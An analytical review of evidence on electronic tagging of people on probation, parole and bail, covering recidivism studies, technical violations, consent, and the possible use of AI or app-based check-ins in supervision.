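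Virginia's local offices can use the same technology as either a reward or a sanction, and can add it to a person's existing requirements. Someone coming off a GPS tag may welcome the app, but someone who has missed a few appointments has to use it in addition to attending appointments.

In *How Biometrics are Helping Reduce Recidivism Rates in Virginia*, Krista Varady, who runs the unit, puts recidivism among its roughly 11,000 people at about 1.4%, compared with roughly 19% for the state. The gap is very weak evidence of the app's effect, because the unit takes only people whom staff have assessed as low-risk, excludes anyone with a recent arrest or a registrable sex offence, and can send people back to their local office. Varady also doesn't say how she measures recidivism or over what period. A fair test would compare similar low-risk people with and without the app.

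### The officer relationship

Kelly, the former probation officer at Revolving Doors, objects to check-ins mainly because they remove human contact. She argues that the relationship with an officer is among the most important influences on whether someone stops offending. A good officer gets people to talk honestly despite having the power to send them back to prison, and treats a lapse as part of a long process. Kelly worries that machine supervision would make some people feel unworthy of human contact, especially those who grew up in care or whom services have repeatedly failed.

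She also says that AI cannot read non-verbal cues. This is the weakest part of her argument, since software can already analyse faces and voices, whether well or badly. But her argument doesn't depend on it, because a person can feel fobbed off with a machine however well it reads those cues.

The American Probation and Parole Association (APPA) is more hopeful, holding that apps can support behaviour change through quick communication as well as check where people are. Support and monitoring can coexist. Michael, who had served more than 23 years, told Criminal Legal News that monitoring calls at work were very uncomfortable, but that he felt lucky to have an understanding parole officer. The officer seems to have made the monitoring bearable, which supports both Kelly's view that the relationship matters and APPA's view that it can be combined with an app. Neither view establishes what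 a low-risk person loses when software replaces a ten-minute meeting that was mostly paperwork, though Kelly would rather improve the meeting.

### Agreeing under threat of prison

People usually sign an agreement before they go on a monitor. Weisburd found little sign that they could negotiate its terms, and a person who expects prison otherwise will sign almost anything. American courts have still given this consent great weight. In 1969 a federal appeals court reasoned that a defendant "could have rejected probation and elected prison", and so had to accept the restrictions that came with probation. Kilgore and colleagues call consent a "golden ticket" for the state, because it makes lawful what would otherwise be unconstitutional.

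One objection is that many people prefer a tag to prison, so taking away the option doesn't help them. Kilgore and colleagues accept that many people have this preference. They quote the legal scholar Michelle Alexander, who predicts that people in prison would almost certainly choose the monitor if it let them live with their families. Her prediction is not a survey result, but it is hard to doubt. Kilgore and colleagues answer that judges can also release people without a monitor. This is a fair point to put to a judge or a legislator, but it is little help to a defence lawyer whose client is in a cell and has been offered a tag. Kilgore and colleagues accept that the lawyer must argue for what the client wants.

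A preference for a tag over prison also shows only that the tag is better for the person choosing, not that they would otherwise have gone to prison. For someone who would otherwise have had a monthly appointment, the relevant choice is between the appointment and the app. Kelly asks whether British officials would treat refusing a face scan as non-compliance, leading to breach or recall, and notes that 5% of people in the UK have no smartphone. She wants the check-ins to be optional, with no punishment for declining. An agency could meet that standard quite easily by offering an ordinary meeting instead.

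Refusal would matter even more with a conversational agent, because the person has to answer it. Someone can wear an electronic tag without saying anything, but an agency could record silence in a required conversation as a missed check-in.

### Ruling some uses out

Some critics would allow AI in criminal justice but keep it away from decisions about liberty. In December 2024 the Center for Justice Innovation, a New York organisation, held a working session for people from technology companies and criminal justice groups. Sara Friedman of the Council of State Governments Justice Center asked for a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable uses. She said the justice system deprives people of their liberty and "shouldn't be using AI to do this."

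*A Line in the Sand*, a 2025 follow-up brief by Adler, Antoine and Varshney, calls for a moratorium on any use of AI that would affect people's liberty or pose a substantial risk of harm. It would still allow software to summarise case notes, match people with services and suggest who needs urgent help. Its examples come from pretrial work, but the same rule would probably permit an AI coach that finds someone a housing charity and rule out an AI agent that recommends revocation.

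Software that suggests who needs urgent help is harder to classify as support or surveillance. A prediction that a man is about to relapse gives a caseworker a reason to ring him and an officer a reason to order a drug test. The software's output is the same either way, so banning certain kinds of software wouldn't be enough. The agency would also need a rule about what staff may do with the prediction. Adler and colleagues expect difficulty winning support for even a temporary moratorium.

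### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters and critics part on six questions.

1. Does monitoring reduce crime? Latzer and Demchsak expect it to deter people who know they are being watched. Kilgore and colleagues see little evidence that it works better than less invasive support. Those who want check-ins only to save staff time can settle for crime not rising.
2. Does it increase violations and returns to prison? If it does, it matters whether officers are catching dangerous breaches earlier or mostly flat batteries and late buses.
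3. How accurate is it? A conversational agent could misunderstand what someone meant, which an officer may find harder to catch than a wrong location.
4. What do staff do after an alert? The same missed check-in could lead to a friendly call or an arrest warrant.
5. Will the uses spread? Weisburd found no written limits on the use of location data in any of her records, and conversations could be more revealing than locations.
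6. Can oversight work? Kelly thinks that strong safeguards, including independent scrutiny and a proper appeal, could make remote check-ins acceptable. Adler and colleagues want enforceable standards but doubt that regulation can keep up with the technology. Weisburd has a deeper worry, that reforming surveillance may make it look legitimate and so harder to abolish.

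## Does electronic monitoring reduce reoffending?

Whether an ankle tag reduces reoffending depends a good deal on what would have happened to the wearer without it. Researchers have found fairly consistent benefits when tags replace prison, which lets wearers keep their homes and perhaps their jobs. Results are mixed when tags don't replace prison, as when they are added to ordinary probation and mostly bring more rules and closer surveillance. These findings apply to a conversational agent only where it would change behaviour in the same way as a tag.

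### Tags instead of prison

Comparing tagged people directly with released prisoners is misleading, because judges tend to give tags to people who seem safer. Williams and Weatherburn found in *Can Electronic Monitoring Reduce Reoffending?* (2019) that in Sydney in the early 2000s, 16% of people who served their sentences on tags faced new charges within a year, against 47% of those who went to prison. After two years the gap was 25 percentage points, but it shrank to about 15 once they allowed for age, sex, type of offence, court history and similar details. They had no data on other things a judge might notice, such as remorse.

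Williams and Weatherburn used differences in how often judges in New South Wales referred people for assessment for home detention with an electronic tag. Judges could make this referral when they had decided that a non-violent offence deserved up to 18 months in custody. Courts assigned judges to courtrooms according to availability and workload, so which judge a person faced was effectively a matter of chance. Judges near the top of the range referred 25% of eligible people, and those near the bottom referred 2%.

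1. They included only people who were eligible for a tag and whom a judge had sentenced either to prison or to home detention.
2. For each person, they worked out how often his judge referred other eligible people, leaving his own case out.
3. They compared people sentenced in the same court in the same year, because the rota was random only within a court.
4. They measured how much the judge's habits affected the sentence. When a judge's referral rate was eight points higher, a person's chance of getting a tag was about five points higher.
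5. They measured how much the same habits affected reoffending. When the referral rate was eight points higher, the share of people back in court within two years was about 0.7 points lower.
6. In effect, they divided the second result by the first. If five extra tags per 100 people stop 0.7 people from reoffending, each tag cuts the chance of reoffending by about 14 points. Without the rounding, the answer was 16 points, or 42% reoffending instead of 58%.

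This calculation is valid only if a judge's preference for tags affects reoffending through the tags alone. A judge who favours tags might also give shorter sentences, for example, but Williams and Weatherburn checked this and found no sign that it distorted the result. Such a judge might also choose custody in borderline cases in order to impose a tag, which would add less serious offenders to the caseload. Judges' referral habits were not significantly linked to the recorded characteristics of the people they sentenced, which makes this less likely.

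The estimate covers only people whose sentence depended on which judge they got, so it can't show what would happen if courts electronically tagged people whom every judge currently sends to prison.

The published version of the study (Williams and Weatherburn, 2022) estimated that electronic monitoring reduced reoffending by 22 percentage points five years after sentencing and 11 points after ten, with 40% fewer offences over the decade. Those are large effects for a sentence of at most 18 months. The ten-year figure is less certain than the five-year one because in the 2019 version, which counted time at liberty instead of time since sentencing, the reduction was no longer statistically significant after six years and was only 3 points by ten years.

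The earlier version also suggests that only younger people benefited. Among those under 30, two-year reoffending fell from 64% to 21%, while older people did no better on a tag than in prison. A 43-point drop is suspiciously large, and splitting a sample makes estimates less precise, so the direction of this finding is more reliable than its size.

### Evidence from other countries

Researchers elsewhere have compared tags with prison in similar ways. *An evaluation of the NSW Domestic Violence Electronic Monitoring program* (Boiteux and Teperski, 2023) summarises four of the better studies.

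| Country | Where the comparison came from | Reported effect of tags compared with prison |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Chance assignment of judges | 48% lower re-arrest rate within a year |
| France | Gradual introduction of tags | 9–11% lower chance of reconviction |
| Norway | Introduction of tags region by region | About 15% lower recidivism within two years |
| England and Wales | Age and sentence-length rules for early release on a tag | 18–37% lower re-arrest rate within two years |

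These are relative reductions, so they look bigger than the Sydney results, which are in percentage points. A 15% relative reduction would lower a 40% reoffending rate to 34%, or by 6 percentage points.

The Argentine result is the most striking and the least reliable. Di Tella and Schargrodsky studied people awaiting trial, some charged with crimes as serious as murder, and used much the same method as Williams and Weatherburn. But judges' habits only weakly predicted who got a tag, so the estimated effect came from dividing by a small and uncertain number. The usual measure of that predictive strength was 4.4, well below the 104.7 that Boiteux and Teperski want as a minimum. When several people shared the same recorded characteristics, the researchers also couldn't tell whose criminal record was whose, so they matched people to records at random.

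In France, Henneguelle and colleagues compared places and periods with and without tags, and Andersen and Telle did much the same in Norway. This avoids the problem of judges picking safer people for tagging, but it assumes that nothing else affecting reoffending changed when the tags arrived. The Norwegian result is still impressive, because tags did better than prison in a country whose prisons put unusual effort into rehabilitation. Williams and Weatherburn cite a study which found that imprisonment there reduces reoffending.

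Marie's English study covered people who served the last part of a prison sentence at home on a tagged curfew. It compared people on either side of the eligibility limits, who should otherwise have been similar. Everyone in the study had already been to prison, so it measured the effect of a shorter stay. The reduction in re-arrests suggests that even a shorter stay may help.

The only randomised trial in this group, by Meuer and Woessner in Germany, found no significant effect on new convictions over three years, but it was far too small to be conclusive. It included 38 people in home detention, half of them tagged, and 54 on early work release. More than a third of the tagged group dropped out.

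None of these studies is decisive, but the larger ones used different methods in different countries and all found better results with tags. These results suggest that replacing a short prison sentence with a tag usually does not increase reoffending and often reduces it.

### Tags added to ordinary supervision

That conclusion is of little use for people who would have been in the community anyway. The best Australian evidence on this group comes from Boiteux and Teperski's own study of men released on parole after domestic violence offences. Staff in New South Wales tracked them by GPS around the clock. If a man entered a buffer zone around his victim's home, staff phoned and told him to leave, and they called the police if he kept going. Some victims carried a paired device, which created an exclusion zone that moved with them.

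Boiteux and Teperski compared 226 tagged parolees with 768 who met the recorded conditions for the programme but weren't on it. Within 12 months at liberty, 66.7% of the tagged group had committed a proven offence, against an estimated 73.8% without tags, a difference of 7.1 percentage points. The rate of domestic violence offences was 10.5 points lower, and the rate of protection order breaches was 8.7 points lower.

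In the raw figures, however, the tagged group did slightly worse, with 66.8% reoffending against 64.7%. The benefit appeared only after Boiteux and Teperski adjusted for the fact that staff had given tags to the riskiest men. They gave more weight to untagged parolees who resembled the tagged men on risk scores, criminal history and other recorded details. This was the right thing to do, but it can't correct for differences that weren't recorded. If officers tagged men who worried them for reasons not on file, the study understates the benefit. It may also overstate the benefit, because the programme turned away men who lived too close to their victims for a tag to be useful, and some of them may have ended up in the comparison group.

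The tagged men were also about 7 percentage points less likely to return to custody within a year. Boiteux and Teperski describe this as significant in their conclusion, but it meets only a looser threshold than they applied to reoffending. If tags made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large between 5% and 10% of the time. The result is encouraging but needs confirming.

### Recent results from England and Wales

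The Ministry of Justice has published several evaluations since 2025. One covers people leaving prison after sentences of a year or more for theft, burglary or robbery. From 2021, those released into 19 police areas had to wear GPS tags for up to a year, while similar people released elsewhere did not. Whether someone was tagged therefore depended largely on where they lived rather than on their officer's opinion of them.

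Sinclair and McAlonan (2025), in *Impact Evaluation of the Acquisitive Crime Electronic Monitoring Project*, report that 26.2% of 500 tagged men committed a proven offence within a year of release, compared with 33.2% of 1,208 matched men. The tagged group also committed a third fewer offences per person. In a slightly different sample, about 62% of each group were recalled to prison, which rules out the explanation that tagged men committed fewer crimes because more of them were back in prison.

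The tagged group excluded men whose monitoring began more than 14 days after release, often because they had nowhere settled to live. Unless the matching also removed similar men from the comparison group, this would make tags look more effective than they are. The result also covers only men tagged within 14 days, which limits how far it applies in practice. In early 2026, the contractor fitted a tag within two attempts for only 62% of requests, according to the National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026).

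People on older curfew tags also reoffended less. *Assessing the effectiveness of Radio Frequency Electronic Monitoring* (Brunton-Smith, 2025) used probation records from 2014 to 2018 to compare people with a tagged curfew to a matched group without one. Among those on community orders, 17% of the tagged group committed an offence that led to a conviction in the first 83 days, the typical length of a tag, against 22% of the matched group. For suspended sentences, the figures were 15% and 18% over 140 days. Three methods of making the groups comparable gave similar results.

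Brunton-Smith (2025) found larger gaps in a companion report that used police records. Over a full year, 40% of tagged people on community orders reoffended, compared with 51% of the matched group. The police and court records cover different offences, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

Both reports measure the effect of a curfew and a tag together. The comparison group had no tagged curfew, so some of the benefit may come from being at home at night. A curfew requires an address, and anyone else living there may have to agree to the equipment. People with a settled home and a cooperative family might well have reoffended less even without a tag. Brunton-Smith had detailed information about housing and relationships for only some of the people he studied, although the results changed little when he used it.

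The latest evaluation is less favourable. Foster and Youle (2026), in *Electronic Monitoring of Domestic Abuse Perpetrators on Licence*, compared 225 tagged people with 225 matched people who qualified for a tag but did not get one. About nine more people in the tagged group had at least one police intelligence report of domestic violence during the tagging period, but the difference was not statistically significant.

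This seems to contradict the Australian result, but the comparison was less favourable to tagging. Probation officers had often decided that a tag was unnecessary or disproportionate for people in the untagged group, so those people may have been less dangerous in ways that the matching missed. Foster and Youle call the analysis experimental and plan a fuller one using reconvictions.

The programmes may also really differ in effectiveness. Staff in New South Wales could phone a man as he approached his victim's home. In England and Wales, the monitoring contract allows 29 to 53 hours before officials must receive the details of a breach, according to the National Audit Office, and a warning two days later is too late to turn him back. Nobody has tested whether the faster response explains the better result.

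### Tags before trial

American evidence on people awaiting trial suggests the opposite. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Pretrial Special Conditions* (Anderson, Valentine and Holman, 2023), a study for the research organisation MDRC, matched people released with GPS tags to similar people released without them. Across about 7,100 cases in two large urban areas, 67.4% of the tagged group avoided a new arrest for six months, compared with 76.1% of the untagged group. In the one area with attendance data, about 86% to 87% of both groups made all their court appearances.

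Tags may not have caused the extra arrests. Before matching, tagged people had higher risk scores and more serious charges, and judges may have known about other risks that the data didn't record. Police may also have caught tagged people more often for the same conduct, or arrested them for breaking the rules of monitoring. Anderson and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. Their result is still hard to reconcile with a strong deterrent effect, which should have reduced arrests.

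People on bail are not on probation or parole, but the finding matters for tagging policy because 34% of the people recorded as tagged in England and Wales in March 2026 were on court bail. Only 14% wore a tag as part of a court sentence, the group that Brunton-Smith studied. About 3% of people serving court orders in mid-2025 had a tag, according to Gormley and Hamilton (2025), in *Electronic Monitoring*.

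### Pooling the studies

Belur, Thornton and colleagues pooled 18 studies in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of the electronic monitoring of offenders*. Overall, tagging was associated with less reoffending, but whether the effect was statistically significant depended on how the studies measured reoffending.

Tagging had no significant effect across studies that measured the proportion of people who had reoffended by a certain date, but it did across studies that used hazard ratios, which compare how quickly people in each group reoffend. This may mean that tags delay offending more than they prevent it. For example, if 40 of 100 people in each group reoffended within two years, but most of the untagged ones did so in the first six months, the hazard ratio could favour tagging even though the proportions were the same. However, only five studies measured timing, so the contrast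 could also reflect other differences between those studies and the rest.

Sinclair and McAlonan quote the pooled results for particular groups. An odds ratio above 1 favours tags. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

| Group or use | Odds ratio | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sex offenders | 2.41 | 1.66–3.49 |
| Instead of prison after conviction | 1.41 | 1.08–1.85 |
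| After release from prison | 1.46 | 0.83–2.56 |
| Before sentence | 0.88 | 0.52–1.48 |
| "High risk" offenders | 1.03 | 0.54–2.10 |

The pooled evidence is too imprecise to show a difference between tags used instead of prison and tags used after release. The estimate for use after release is slightly higher, and it is non-significant only because its interval is wide.

The result for sex offenders is the clearest, but it comes from very few studies. The 2017 version of the review included three, according to the College of Policing's *Electronic monitoring of offenders*. In that version, studies that measured reconviction or reimprisonment found a significant reduction overall, while those that measured re-arrest or parole violations did not. This is consistent with the concern about the American pretrial results, that closer supervision can lead to more arrests and violations without any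 increase in crime.

Boiteux and Teperski object that Belur and colleagues included weak studies, which probably biased the pooled results. The criticism is fair, because only two of the 18 studies assigned people at random and many were small. If one study compares lower-risk tagged people with higher-risk untagged people and another does the opposite, averaging them doesn't produce a fair comparison. The Sydney study and the large English ones therefore deserve more weight than the pooled average, though the review is still a useful warning against quoting any single result as the effect of tagging.

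### Why tags might reduce reoffending

The simplest explanation is that people behave better while they are wearing a tag. Brunton-Smith's results for community orders fit this well. Tagged people committed fewer offences than a matched untagged group during the tagging period, but in the year after the order ended, courts reconvicted 39% of the tagged group and 38% of the matched group. That comparison may hide a small lasting benefit, because more of the untagged group had reoffended during the order and some may have been in prison for the following year. Among people on suspended sentences, tagging was followed by a modest lasting difference, with courts reconvicting 30% of the tagged group and 33% of the others.

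Better behaviour while tagged could come from fear of getting caught or from having to stay in at night. In the theft and robbery scheme, police submitted about 1.2 million crimes for comparison with the movements of tagged people, which produced some 32,000 alerts but only 237 charges by the end of 2024. An unknown share of those charges were against people who weren't in the scheme. If the scheme deterred theft, it must have done so mainly because people thought they would get caught, and that belief could fade as they learned how rarely it happened.

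Sinclair and McAlonan's figures are also somewhat at odds with the idea that tags reduce offending only while they are worn. If tags merely postponed offending, the tagged men who reoffended should have done so later than the reoffenders in the comparison group. They took an average of 140 days, against 131 for the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A conversational agent would probably deter people less than a tag does, because an agent that asks someone where he was last night relies on his answer, while a curfew tag registers that he was out at midnight. An agency could connect the agent to location data, but then most of the deterrent effect would come from the tracking.

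Avoiding prison is a better explanation than deterrence for the long-lasting effects in Sydney. Reoffending was still lower five years after a sentence of 18 months or less, which a deterrent that works only while someone wears a tag could not explain. Williams and Weatherburn also measured reoffending from the end of the tagged sentence, and the two-year reduction grew from 16 to 19 points. This check somewhat overstates the benefit of tags because it excluded 36 people who had gone to prison for new offences committed while tagged, but they are too few to explain the whole effect.

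People in prison can lose their jobs and family ties and be surrounded by other offenders. This might harm young people most, which would fit the finding that only people under 30 benefited from electronic tags. Williams and Weatherburn say they can't separate these influences, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

If tags help mainly by keeping people out of prison, Kilgore's objection about net-widening is stronger, and it applies to software too. The Sydney results would support AI check-ins only if courts used the check-ins to release people they would otherwise have locked up, but current check-ins mostly replace or add to meetings with probation officers.

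Services that come with the tag may also help. People on home detention in Sydney also had to follow a weekly schedule, take random drug and alcohol tests and often look for work or attend counselling. Officers with small caseloads visited them frequently. About half of the 18 studies that Belur and colleagues pooled also combined tags with other services or conditions, so it is hard to attribute the results to the tag alone.

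Direct tests give this explanation little support. In the 2017 review, tagging with services did no better than tagging alone. In Brunton-Smith's study, tagged curfews apparently worked without other requirements. During the tagging period, people on community orders whose only requirement was a tagged curfew had a reconviction rate 4 percentage points lower than their matched group. The difference was 3 points for people who also had treatment, unpaid work or other requirements.

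Services may help high-risk people more than low-risk people. Brunton-Smith cites Canadian research by Bonta and colleagues in which high-risk people who were tagged and took a course in changing patterns of thinking reoffended less than prisoners with similar risk scores. Low-risk people given the same combination did worse than comparable prisoners. A coaching app that sent everyone to the same programmes could similarly lead to worse results for low-risk people.

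Tags may also help people stick to the rest of their sentence. Tagged people on community orders were more likely to complete their other requirements and received fewer warning letters. Software that helped people get to appointments might have a similar effect without tracking anyone, but a tagged curfew is much stricter than a phone message, so its results are a poor guide to how well the software would work.

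## Does closer monitoring send more people back to prison?

Electronic tagging can reduce crime and still send more people back to prison, because it also reveals late returns home and other breaches that staff would otherwise have missed. The number of revocations equals the number of people who break a rule, times the chance that staff find out, times the chance of revocation once they know. Monitoring raises the chance that staff find out, but it may also deter some people from breaking rules. The chance of revocation after staff find a breach depends on the agency and the courts.

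Suppose 1,000 people on probation have a curfew, and 300 of them break it over a year. Officers who make occasional home visits catch 20% of those 300, and courts revoke probation for half of the people caught. Electronic tags then raise the detection rate to 80%.

| | Break curfew | Staff find out | Revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervision | 300 | 60 | 30 |
| Tags that deter nobody | 300 | 240 | 120 |
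| Tags that deter a third of rule-breakers | 200 | 160 | 80 |
| Tags that deter three-quarters of rule-breakers | 75 | 60 | 30 |

Tags quadruple detection in this example, so even if they deterred a third of rule-breakers, revocations would rise from 30 to 80. They would have to deter three-quarters of rule-breakers to keep revocations level. If they deterred only a third, courts could still hold revocations at 30 by being more lenient and revoking about 19% of the people caught instead of half.

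Some supporters of tagging expect deterrence to be strong enough to reduce incarceration. *A step in the right detection*, from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, suggests that many people already under supervision might face a lower risk of incarceration if they wore a tag. The center would like fewer people to be under supervision, but more of those who remain to wear tags, backed by clear rules.

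Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught, while revocations depend on how likely they actually are to be caught. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Smith and Robson, 2022) recounts how Californian law enforcement went to court to keep evidence of faulty GPS tags secret, arguing that disclosure would help people evade monitoring. A tag that people trust but that often fails would deter more breaches than it detects. Software that picked up a curfew breach from a casual remark might detect more breaches than it deters, because people would not expect the remark to be used against them.

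### Tags and violation charges in Chicago

The most detailed evidence comes from *Release, Detain, or Surveil?* (Rivera 2022), which covers about 51,000 felony cases that went through the main bond court in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, between July 2013 and December 2015. The defendants were awaiting trial, not on probation or parole. Those who were monitored wore radio-frequency tags under house arrest and needed approval two days ahead to go out for work or school. Anyone who left home without permission could go back to jail and face a new charge, such as escape. A breach that would count as a technical violation elsewhere could therefore appear in the county's records as a new criminal case.

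Seven judges shared an irregular rota, with one sitting each day. Rivera could therefore compare people whose judge favoured tags with similar people whose judge did not, much as Williams and Weatherburn did in Sydney. Compared with plain release, tagging cut missed court dates by 5.5 percentage points, from about 12%, but raised the chance of a new case before trial by 7.1 points, from about 17%. Rivera notes that the tag may have improved attendance by reminding people of their court dates, which a text message could also do.

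He also estimated the average effect across a broader range of defendants, and some of the answers changed.

| Outcome, tag compared with release | People whose treatment depended on their judge | Average across the middle range of defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | −5.5 points | −9.8 points |
| Any new case before trial | +7.1 points | Close to zero |
| Serious charge | +1.6 points, not significant | No significant effect |
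| Low-level charge | +3.5 points | −3 points, weakly significant |
| Bond violation or escape charge | +4 points | +3.2 points |

The estimated effect on low-level charges (drug offences and misdemeanours) changes direction between the two columns because they average over different people. Rivera ranked defendants by how willing judges seemed to release them, after allowing for their charges and records. Tags raised the chance of a new case among defendants judges were least willing to release and, if anything, lowered it among those they would readily release. The judge comparison gives most weight to people whose treatment varied most from judge to judge. If judges were reluctant to release many of these people, as Rivera suspects was true in his parallel comparison of tags with jail, the average effect would be an increase in new charges.

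The broader estimate weights people evenly, but it leaves out nearly half the range, at both ends, and assumes that judges would agree on how to rank defendants who looked the same on paper. Low-level charges are therefore poor evidence for either side, and the 7.1-point rise in new cases is less certain than it looks. The rise in violation charges is more reliable because it appears in both columns. It shrinks to 1.4 points but remains significant when Rivera estimates what would have happened if judges had tagged the people they released.

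Among tagged people, about 55% of new cases with a violation charge included no other criminal charge, while in the other 45% prosecutors alleged a crime as well. Charges can also rise while crime falls. Much as in the curfew example, Rivera reasons that arrests rise unless crime falls by proportionally more than detection rises. He found signs that low-level crime might fall that much, at least in the broader estimate, but no good evidence that serious crime would.

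Rivera's results for prison sentences are less clear. The judge comparison showed no significant change, while the broader estimate showed a 15-point rise in the chance of incarceration for the average defendant but only 1.8 points for the people judges had released. He regards these figures as suggestive at best. They also cover only the sentence at the end of the case, so they don't measure how many people went back to jail for breaking the rules of the tag before their case ended.

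All these figures come from Rivera's 2022 draft. The published version extends the sample to May 2017, according to Rivera's *Supplemental Appendix* (2025), so its estimates may not match these exactly. Most other ways of classifying who was on a tag gave similar results. Adding misdemeanour cases made tags look more costly compared with release, but that check didn't allow for differences between people accused of misdemeanours and those accused of felonies.

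Rivera has also estimated the extent of net-widening. In *Analyzing the Effects of Electronic Pretrial Monitoring*, an interview with Arnold Ventures, which supports his research, he says that judges would otherwise have released about half the people they tagged. This is better evidence than a count of tags because he could see how courts treated similar people before the county expanded tagging in 2013. The violation charges are easier to justify for the half who would otherwise have been in jail. Tagging made them about 5 percentage points less likely than detained people to be sentenced to incarceration, even though being at home gave them more opportunity to get into trouble.

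Cook County was also unusual in using tags as the only form of supervision, which very few American jurisdictions do, according to the county's *Electronic Monitoring Review* (2022). A caseworker might have resolved some breaches before they became charges. Illinois has since raised the standard for charging people with escape, guaranteed tagged people time for essential errands and required a review of their monitoring every 60 days, according to Chicago Appleseed (2025), a court reform group. Those changes could reduce violation charges even if tagged people behaved as before.

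### Fewer offences and more breaches in South Australia

A South Australian study found that tagged men reoffended less but committed more technical violations. Sced and colleagues (2020) compared 197 men accused of domestic violence, who were on bail with a tag and a home detention condition, with similar men on bail without a tag. In Boiteux and Teperski's summary, the hazard ratio for any new offence was 0.45, so at any given time a tagged man who had not yet reoffended was less than half as likely to do so as an untagged one. The ratio for technical violations was 2.14, so tagged men committed them at more than twice the rate of untagged men.

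Boiteux and Teperski attribute much of that second result to surveillance. Among the tagged men who breached, 14% had removed the equipment and 4% had failed to maintain it, neither of which an untagged man can do. Another 9% had gone somewhere unapproved and 6% had entered an exclusion zone. Among the untagged men who breached, 2% had entered an exclusion zone and none had breached in the other three ways.

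These four types of breach don't seem to explain the whole gap. If the hazard ratio is treated roughly as a ratio of numbers, 214 tagged men breached for every 100 untagged men who did. At most 33% of those tagged men, about 71, had committed one of the four types, compared with two of the untagged men. That accounts for at most 69 of the extra 114 men, or about 60%. The tag may also have led staff to notice other breaches, or the tagged men may have broken more rules, since they had a home detention condition to break.

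Reoffending may have fallen partly because some men were back in custody for breaches. The matching also could not account for everything that led a court to tag one man and not another. The study is therefore good evidence that reoffending can fall while technical violations rise, but weaker evidence of how much tagging caused either change.

South Australia's government has since made much the same point, saying in the Premier of South Australia's *More strict monitoring to support strong bail laws* that more tagging helps staff detect breaches and that one incident can produce several. Police laid 16,700 charges for bail breaches in 2024, up 7% in a year, though this total counts charges, not people, and covers everyone on bail, tagged or not. According to the Premier's *More real time monitoring for community safety*, any breach can lead to up to two more years in custody, and even the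 slightest tampering with a device counts as a breach.

### How people break the rules of a tag

Court records show that someone broke a rule but seldom why. Smith and Robson interviewed 66 people whom San Francisco courts had put on GPS tags before trial. The sample wasn't random, so its percentages may not hold for people on tags in general, but the interviews help explain how violations happen.

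Charging the device was the most common difficulty among the rules that applied to everyone. It was a problem for 43% of people, and one said the battery sometimes needed charging three times a day. Of those who had trouble charging, 44% were reported to the court for non-compliance, compared with 31% of the rest. The figure was 80% among the few who had trouble over tampering with or removing the tag. Smith and Robson infer that the authorities gave most people a warning for a flat battery and took a removed tag much more seriously.

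People without stable housing found it harder to charge their tags, and 64% of them reported trouble with it. One man sleeping on the streets couldn't charge his tag or his phone, so he couldn't ring in as required when the tag sounded an alarm, and he ended up back in custody. Another left his housing programme to use drugs and had no phone to report his new address. The sheriff's office tried to reach him by making the tag buzz. "It's like a dog on a leash," he said, because he knew they were telling him something but not what.

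Such stories are better evidence than the overall comparison by housing, because only 11 people had unstable housing. Five of them (46%) had a non-compliance report, and about four would have had one at the 35% rate of the others. The difference is clearer for people with both a mental health disorder and a drug or alcohol problem, who were about 28 of the 66. Half of them had a report, compared with 26% of everyone else.

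Some people broke a rule while doing what a probation officer would normally encourage. One man passed an organisation that might help him find housing and went in to register without asking permission. The sheriff's office took away his privileges. In another case, the authorities made the mistake. A housing programme moved a man from one hotel to another during the pandemic, and he rang a week ahead with the new address and the times of the move. Nobody logged the call, and the sheriff's office tried to cite him for leaving home. He avoided the citation only because he remembered the name of an officer he had spoken to, who could confirm his account.

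People who had intensive case management as well as a tag were more likely to have a non-compliance report than people with a tag alone (45% against 25%). They had to follow extra rules, and some had less than two hours a week for errands. However, courts gave intensive case management to the people with the greatest needs, who might have struggled under any rules.

Across the whole San Francisco programme, only 38% of completed periods on a tag ended successfully. Of those that ended unsuccessfully in 2021, 54% involved a non-compliance report, 36% a missed court date and 16% a new arrest. Just over half of the people in these cases were in custody within a week. These figures include no untagged group for comparison, but Smith and Robson cite a study of nearby Santa Clara County that had one. It found that people on tags were more than three times as likely as untagged people to have their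 release revoked for failing to meet its conditions.

### Experiments with closer supervision

In all the studies described so far, courts may have tagged people who were more likely to break rules anyway. Two American experiments avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to intensive or ordinary supervision. They mostly tested closer contact with officers rather than tags, so they are less relevant to GPS but arguably more relevant to conversational AI.

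The larger study, run by the research organisation RAND, covered about 2,000 people at 14 sites in the late 1980s. Officers on the intensive programmes had smaller caseloads, saw people more often and ordered more drug tests. Petersilia and Turner reported in 1993 that 65% of people under intensive supervision had a technical violation within a year, compared with 38% of those under ordinary supervision. Police arrested 37% of the intensive group and 33% of the ordinary group, so there was no sign that closer supervision prevented crime. But 27% of the intensive group went to prison, compared with 19% of the ordinary group.

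People were randomly assigned to each kind of supervision, so a riskier group can't explain the 27-point gap in violations. The gap probably arose both because officers noticed more violations and because the extra requirements gave people more rules to break. The prison gap was 8 points, or about three extra people sent to prison for every ten extra people with a recorded violation. Courts and parole boards evidently dealt with many of the violations in other ways.

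Hyatt and Barnes (2017) found a similar pattern in Philadelphia, in an experiment with 832 people on probation whom a statistical model had identified as likely to commit serious crimes. After a year, the groups under intensive and ordinary supervision did not differ significantly in new offences. The intensive group had more technical violations, and its members were more likely to be incarcerated. They were also more likely to abscond, meaning they stopped reporting. Someone who has missed two weekly appointments may reasonably be afraid to attend the third, and if close supervision frightens people away, officers will learn less about them than they would under looser supervision.

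### The evidence from Florida

Florida's results are hard to reconcile with this evidence. Bales and colleagues at Florida State University (2010) compared about 5,000 medium- and high-risk people on tags with about 267,000 people supervised without them. They estimated that tagging cut the risk of failure by 31%. Failure included revocation for a technical violation as well as new crimes and absconding, so if tags had mainly exposed more rule-breaking, the failure rate should have risen.

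An earlier study by Padgett, Bales and Blomberg (2006) looked at technical violations separately. Among more than 75,000 people on home confinement in Florida, those with tags were less likely to have their supervision revoked for a technical violation or a new crime, and less likely to abscond. Neither study assigned people at random, but both were large and adjusted for many differences between the groups. Courts also usually tag riskier people, which would make tags look worse than they are. These studies contradict the critics' claim that tags inevitably lead to more revocations.

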